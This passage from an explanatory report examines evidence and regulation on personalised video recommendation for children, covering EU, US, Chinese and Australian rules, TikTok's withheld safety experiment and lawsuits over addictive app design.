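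Keshav Agrawal, Susan Athey and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test whether recommendation itself helps children in India who use an app to learn to read English (*Personalized Recommendations in EdTech*, 2022). A recommendation system chose stories for some children individually, while others got stories that editors picked for everyone in their school year.

In a rare randomised test of personalisation with children, those given personal recommendations read about 60% more stories in the part of the app that used them, and used the app about 14% more overall, than those without them. Both groups had the same stories available, so the benefit can't have come from better material. The gains were larger for children with unusual tastes and for those who had already used the app a lot.

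The trial measured how much the children read, not how well they read afterwards. More practice probably helps with reading, but the extra 14% could have replaced other reading. The result also depends on the catalogue. Every story on the app was meant to teach English, so increasing engagement also increased practice. On a general video service, the same method could just as easily lead a child to watch more prank videos.

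## What have governments and companies changed, and with what result?

Several governments now regulate personalised recommendation, but nobody has published evidence that these rules have changed children's attention or mood. Minimum ages are easier to evaluate, and the first study of Australia's minimum age found that most under-16s were still using the restricted platforms after three months.

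| Measure | What it acts on | Status in December 2026 | Measured effect on children |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Recommendation, autoplay, endless scrolling | In force; three preliminary findings against TikTok this year | None published |
| EU KIDS Act | The same features, plus access by age | Proposed in September 2026 | None yet |
| New York and California feed laws | Recommendation | Passed in 2024; California's age checks due in January 2027 | None published |
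| China's algorithm rules | Recommendation and time | In force since 2022 | None published for video feeds |
| Australia's minimum age of 16 | Access to accounts | In force since December 2025 | No clear drop in use after three months |
| UK minimum age of 16 | Access to services | Plan announced in June 2026 | None yet |
| TikTok's one-hour prompt | Time | In place since 2023 | About 1.5 minutes less a day |

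None of these measures limits how short clips can be or how often the subject changes, although switching between clips seemed to be what disrupted adults in experiments.

### Rules on recommendation in Europe

Since August 2023 the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their feed that doesn't rely on profiling, the use of data about the individual user. Researchers used this option to test TikTok without personalisation. But companies can leave the personalised feed as the default, and few children are likely to find the setting and then put up with duller videos.

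The DSA also requires platforms that children can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. Because this requirement is vague, the European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines in July 2025 on how to comply. The final text (European Union, 2025) recommends that platforms turn autoplay and streaks off by default for minors, and let them reset their recommendations "completely and permanently". It also recommends that when a child presses a button such as "Not interested", the effect should last.

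Under the guidelines, platforms should also prioritise explicit signals, such as topics a child has chosen, over implicit ones such as watch time. This would change the scoring formula substantially. A feed that used only explicit signals would not adjust when the invented ten-year-old let the marble-run clip play twice or when a teenager paused on a sad video. But a four-year-old gives few explicit signals, so the system would have to choose videos on some other basis, such as popularity or an editor's judgement.

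Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required services to keep the most harmful material, including videos that encourage self-harm or eating disorders, out of children's feeds. The Act still allows those feeds to be as personalised and endless as before.

### Three findings against TikTok

On 6 February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breaches the Digital Services Act. Its announcement, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), names infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender. The Commission accuses TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also considers TikTok's time limits too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding of parents' time and skill. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite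 scroll, add effective breaks and adapt its recommendations.

*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

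A second finding, in July, concerned TikTok's settings, which allow it to recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. The European Commission wants this to stop.

The third, on 6 November, directly concerns personalised recommendations. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that, according to officials, no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before.

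Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips, because they were concerned about repetition rather than any single video. They concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed are ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that selecting "Not interested" stops working after a while. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate".

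We would expect the claim about refreshing to hold for a system that learns from watch time. If the invented child who slightly prefers animal clips to building clips resets the feed and keeps watching the same way, the feed will be back to 88% animal clips after ten rounds of recommendations.

The claim about "Not interested" is harder to assess. In the audit by Kaplan and colleagues, the button worked better than skipping, but an old subject could still return if the account started watching it again. The Commission may have seen something similar or worse. Outside researchers can't check its result because it keeps its test methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

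None of the three findings is a final decision, and TikTok can still examine the evidence and reply. Even a final decision would not establish that the feed has harmed children's mental health. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the case depends on whether TikTok diligently assessed the risks and took reasonable, proportionate and effective steps against them. The Commission can win by showing that TikTok neglected a plausible risk. That seems a sensible standard for a safety law, since a good study of harm could take a decade, but it requires less evidence than a scientist would need to conclude that the feed harms children.

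### From guidelines to binding rules

Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that the EU's action against TikTok will lead to real reform only if binding rules follow. Her organisation, Amnesty International, has published research on depressive content in TikTok's feed.

The Commission proposed such rules on 17 September 2026 in the KIDS Act. Galissaire (2026), in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*, describes the Act as turning parts of the 2025 guidelines into specific obligations. It would bar social media and video platforms from using designs intended or likely to encourage compulsive use by minors. Examples include autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and features that take away a benefit if users don't return regularly.

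The proposal would also stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that this provision came directly from the TikTok investigation. Platforms already combine engagement with other factors, such as a penalty for low-quality material, so a company might argue that it does not rely "solely" on engagement and therefore complies.

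Children under 13 would not be allowed their own accounts, though a parent could give them access to some video services designed for younger children. At 13 and 14, they could have a "mini account" that a parent sets up and supervises. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, reports that services would have to cap these accounts at an hour a day. From 15, teenagers could open their own accounts, but the design rules would still protect them until they turned 18.

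The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, and the Commission has been collecting comments on it, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act*. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, objects that the act duplicates existing law. This is partly true, since the DSA already covers many of the same features. But the KIDS Act would require investigations to finish within 90 days, while the Commission has still not made a final decision on these designs in the DSA investigation of TikTok it opened in February 2024.

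### American feed laws and free speech

New York and California passed laws in 2024 against what they call "addictive feeds". Both laws forbid platforms from giving a minor a feed based on the minor's data unless a parent consents. Without consent, the minor can still search for videos and see posts from accounts they follow.

Of all the laws, these most resemble the experiments that switch personalisation off. If children responded like the adults in India who received random posts, they would spend perhaps a third less time on the app. The effect would probably be smaller, because posts from accounts a child follows are more appealing than random ones and many parents will consent to personalisation. Children could also still scroll endlessly through posts from accounts they follow.

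New York's law takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general completes the rules, which were published in draft in September 2025. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, immediately challenged California's law. It argued that the First Amendment protects choosing and ordering posts because this is a form of editing, like a newspaper's choice of stories.

One argument against treating recommendations as speech is that nobody at the company expresses anything when software moves a clip up the list because a child watched the last one twice. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that a platform is expressing itself when it arranges posts according to its own content rules, but it did not decide whether this applies to feeds that respond solely to how users behave. The scoring formula combines a penalty for low-quality videos, which looks like an editor's judgement,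 with the predicted chance that a child will finish a clip, which does not.

In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block California's feed rule as a whole, because whether a particular feed counts as speech depends on how it works. But it blocked a separate rule about hiding like counts. Google, Meta and TikTok then brought their own cases. California's requirement to check users' ages is due to start on 1 January 2027.

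Children also have a right to free expression, which is a stronger objection to minimum ages than to feed laws. A feed law leaves every video available to a child who looks for it, while an account ban stops the child from posting. Simeon de Brouwer of European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, told Smalley that Greta Thunberg could not have launched her climate campaign without online services. Thunberg was 15 when she began her school strike in 2018, so she could have had her own account under the EU proposal but not under Australia's law.

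### China's limits

China acted earlier and went further. Since March 2022, its rules on recommendation algorithms have required services to let users switch personalisation off and have banned them from using algorithms to get minors addicted. Douyin had already put users under 14 into a youth mode in September 2021. That mode lets them watch for up to 40 minutes a day, only between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., and shows them selected videos, many of them educational.

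There is no good public evidence on whether the youth mode has improved Chinese children's attention. Many surveys of heavy short-video use among Chinese pupils were done after these rules began, so the rules have evidently not ended it. Children can get round the limits by using an adult's account.

In 2019, the Chinese government introduced a similar policy for video games, restricting how long minors could play. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than 7 billion hours of play in China from before and after the change, and reported in 2023 that they had found no credible evidence of a drop in heavy play. Their data did not identify players' ages, so adults' play could have hidden a drop among children. The study period also ended before the government tightened the limits considerably in 2021.

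### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. The platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-January 2026, according to the country's online safety regulator. That is far more than the number of Australian children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or inactive.

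*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 436 people aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect and 408 of them again about three months afterwards. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. A third of those with their own accounts reported no age check. Where there was a check, it was often just a question about the user's age.

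| Age group | Used social media every day, before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% |
| Over 16 | 80% | 89% |

Use among 12- and 13-year-olds stayed about the same. In the table, daily use fell by 9 percentage points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by 9 among older teenagers, whom the law doesn't cover. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut their daily use by 18 points. But part of that gap is probably chance, because the groups were small and there is no obvious reason why daily use among older teenagers should have jumped in three months.

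In their main test, which was stricter, Barnes and colleagues used regression discontinuity to compare adolescents just under 16 with those just over it, and found no clear jump in use at the sixteenth birthday. The two groups should be nearly identical except that the law covers only the younger group, so a sudden jump would have been good evidence that the law had an effect.

That result is weaker evidence against the law than it seems. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a drop in daily use from 90% to 45%, so the study could easily have missed a drop of 10 or 20 points. The law is also likely to be least effective around a child's sixteenth birthday, because software that estimates age from a selfie can't reliably tell a child of 15 years and 11 months from one of 16. It should do better with a 12-year-old.

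The study shows that the law had not taken most under-16s off these platforms by early 2026. Smalley reports that researchers working for the Australian government similarly estimated that 61% of children aged 12 to 15 could still get into accounts on major platforms. Parliament responded in September by doubling the maximum fine to A$99 million. Barnes and colleagues planned to question their participants again in December 2026, when the platforms would have had a year to improve their checks.

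The law restricts accounts, so children can still watch some videos without logging in. A child who watches YouTube logged out may get less personalised recommendations, but also loses any protection a teenager's account provides.

Other governments are acting before better results are available. Barnes and colleagues note that the UK announced plans in June 2026 to stop platforms from offering services to under-16s, much as Australia does but with additional restrictions. The trial in Bradford will not report until 2027. France's National Assembly has passed a minimum age of 15.

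### Proving how old a user is

A minimum age works only if platforms can tell how old people are, and critics object that this means checking everyone's age. In *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*, LaCasse reports that Daniel Friedlaender of CCIA Europe said storing identity documents and links between children and parents would create "an attractive target for cybercriminals". De Brouwer adds that people without identity papers or a smartphone could lose access.

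The Commission has responded with an app that lets users prove their age to a platform without revealing who they are. A trusted organisation confirms the user's age once, and the app then gives the platform only a yes or no. The platform doesn't see the user's identity document, and the organisation can't tell which platform requested the check. This deals with much of the privacy objection if companies use the app, but it doesn't help people without documents.

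The app is less useful for proving a child's age than an adult's. It is designed mainly to prove that someone is over 18, and it can prove younger ages only in countries with a valid way to certify them. Elsewhere, a 15-year-old may have to rely on software that estimates age from a face. The 2025 guidelines give a hypothetical example of such software with a two-year margin of error, and treat it as inadequate for enforcing a minimum age of 13. With that margin, the software could estimate a 15-year-old's age as anywhere from 13 to 17.

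The KIDS Act partly avoids this problem. According to Galissaire, its design rules would apply to every user unless the platform has established that the user is over 18. Children would get the safer feed without proving their age, while adults who wanted endless scrolling back would have to prove theirs. This seems better than asking a 12-year-old to identify themselves, though some adults will dislike it.

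### What companies changed themselves

In March 2023, TikTok gave every user under 18 a default limit of 60 minutes a day. A teenager who reaches it can continue by entering a passcode. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported on internal TikTok documents from a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky. In the company's tests, the limit reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, or about 1.4%. TikTok said that the lawsuit quoted its documents misleadingly and out of context.

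A child can type a passcode in a few seconds, so it works more as a reminder than as a limit. The result is consistent with the Commission's complaint that these tools are easy to dismiss. It also suggests that other default settings may have little effect if a child can override them alone.

Instagram began moving teenagers into "Teen Accounts" in September 2024. These accounts are private by default, mute notifications overnight and remind users to leave after an hour. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. In 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, worked with academic researchers and campaign groups to test 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers. They judged that 8 worked as described and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta called the report misleading. The testers included critics of the company, so others should repeat the work, but Meta has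 published little that would allow a fair comparison.

In 2021, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. It later set limits on repeatedly recommending teenagers videos that idealise certain body types. In January 2026, it announced that parents could limit the time their children spend scrolling through Shorts, and would later be able to set that limit to zero. This control is unusual because it removes the fast, endless part of the service but leaves longer videos available. Offering it to randomly chosen families would be a good way to test its effects, but YouTube has published no results.

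TikTok and Instagram also let users reset their recommendations, which could help a teenager who has recovered from a bad few months.

### The protection TikTok withheld

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness and break-ups. On 4 August 2026 Bloomberg revealed, from a confidential company document, that some users had gone without the protection so that TikTok could measure the difference. TikTok had not announced this. Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*, puts the unprotected group at 10% of American users, or about 15 million people.

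One of them was Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York State. TikTok placed his account in the group on 25 January 2022, and he died by suicide the following month. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* reports that the company's review found he had watched 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, or about 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and 10% broke TikTok's own rules. The review stated that the protections "did not take effect on this user by design" (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

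According to the document quoted by Fortune (2026), people were left out to balance safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU" (daily active users). TikTok told Bloomberg that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *US senators slam TikTok’s ‘depraved’ experiment*. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company on 19 August with 13 requests for information.

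A comparison group is the normal way to find out whether a change works, and the senators accept this in their letter, which the U.S. Senate published. They object that TikTok seemed more interested in engagement than in safety, and that the group included minors. The second objection is particularly strong, because a medical researcher who wanted to withhold a protection from children would need consent, independent oversight and a plan to stop if the children came to harm. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that TikTok had any of these.

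Nobody can tell from one boy's account whether the protection would have saved him. In any group of 15 million people, some will die by suicide in any month, whatever they watch. Finding out would require comparing the unprotected group with the other 90% of users, for instance on how many videos about self-harm they saw and how many searched for help. TikTok was able to make this comparison on a larger scale than any university could. It has published no results, so the experiment put children at possible risk without adding to public knowledge.

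### How a reminder can retrain a feed

Luo and colleagues studied a bedtime campaign that was meant to reduce late-night viewing but increased it, apparently because it revealed an interest in celebrity videos that the recommendation system had not detected.

The campaign supplied evidence that ordinary use would not have produced. Luo and colleagues describe an "inaction zone", in which a system shows someone so little of a subject that ordinary use never produces enough evidence to change the recommendations.

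The platform may have sincerely wanted people to go to bed, but its software treated their responses to the prompt as evidence of their tastes. TikTok similarly interrupts younger teenagers' feeds after 10 p.m. with a breathing exercise and calming music. A prompt without celebrities may not reveal any hidden interest, so it won't necessarily backfire in the same way. But regulators who require screen breaks should ask companies to exclude responses to these prompts from the data that train the feed, and to measure use over the following weeks rather than on the same night.

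### Lawsuits over design

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Families who sue therefore argue that the product itself is defective, and point to features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications.

The first of these cases to reach a jury began in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and said they had worsened her depression and other problems. TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap, settled before the trial. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her about $6 million. Both companies disputed the verdict, and YouTube said it was a streaming platform rather than a social media site. Axios' *TikTok pressed by senators over experiment that withheld safety measures* (2026) describes many more lawsuits in progress across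 the country over allegedly addictive designs.

The jurors had to decide, on the balance of probabilities, whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in one woman's harm. They heard evidence about her life that no survey could collect, but they couldn't know how she would have grown up without the apps. They also judged the apps' design as a whole, so the verdict doesn't separate the effect of recommendation from that of notifications or endless scrolling. A single $6 million award is trivial to Meta, but thousands of similar awards would not be, so the verdict may still change products faster than research does.

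Other cases involving children have had less to do with feeds. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about how safe its services were for children, in a case centred on sexual exploitation. Tubefilter reports that in August, TikTok and ByteDance agreed to pay up to $400 million to settle US Department of Justice accusations that they had illegally collected children's data. TikTok also settled with the state of Alabama, but EU officials told Martin that the settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.
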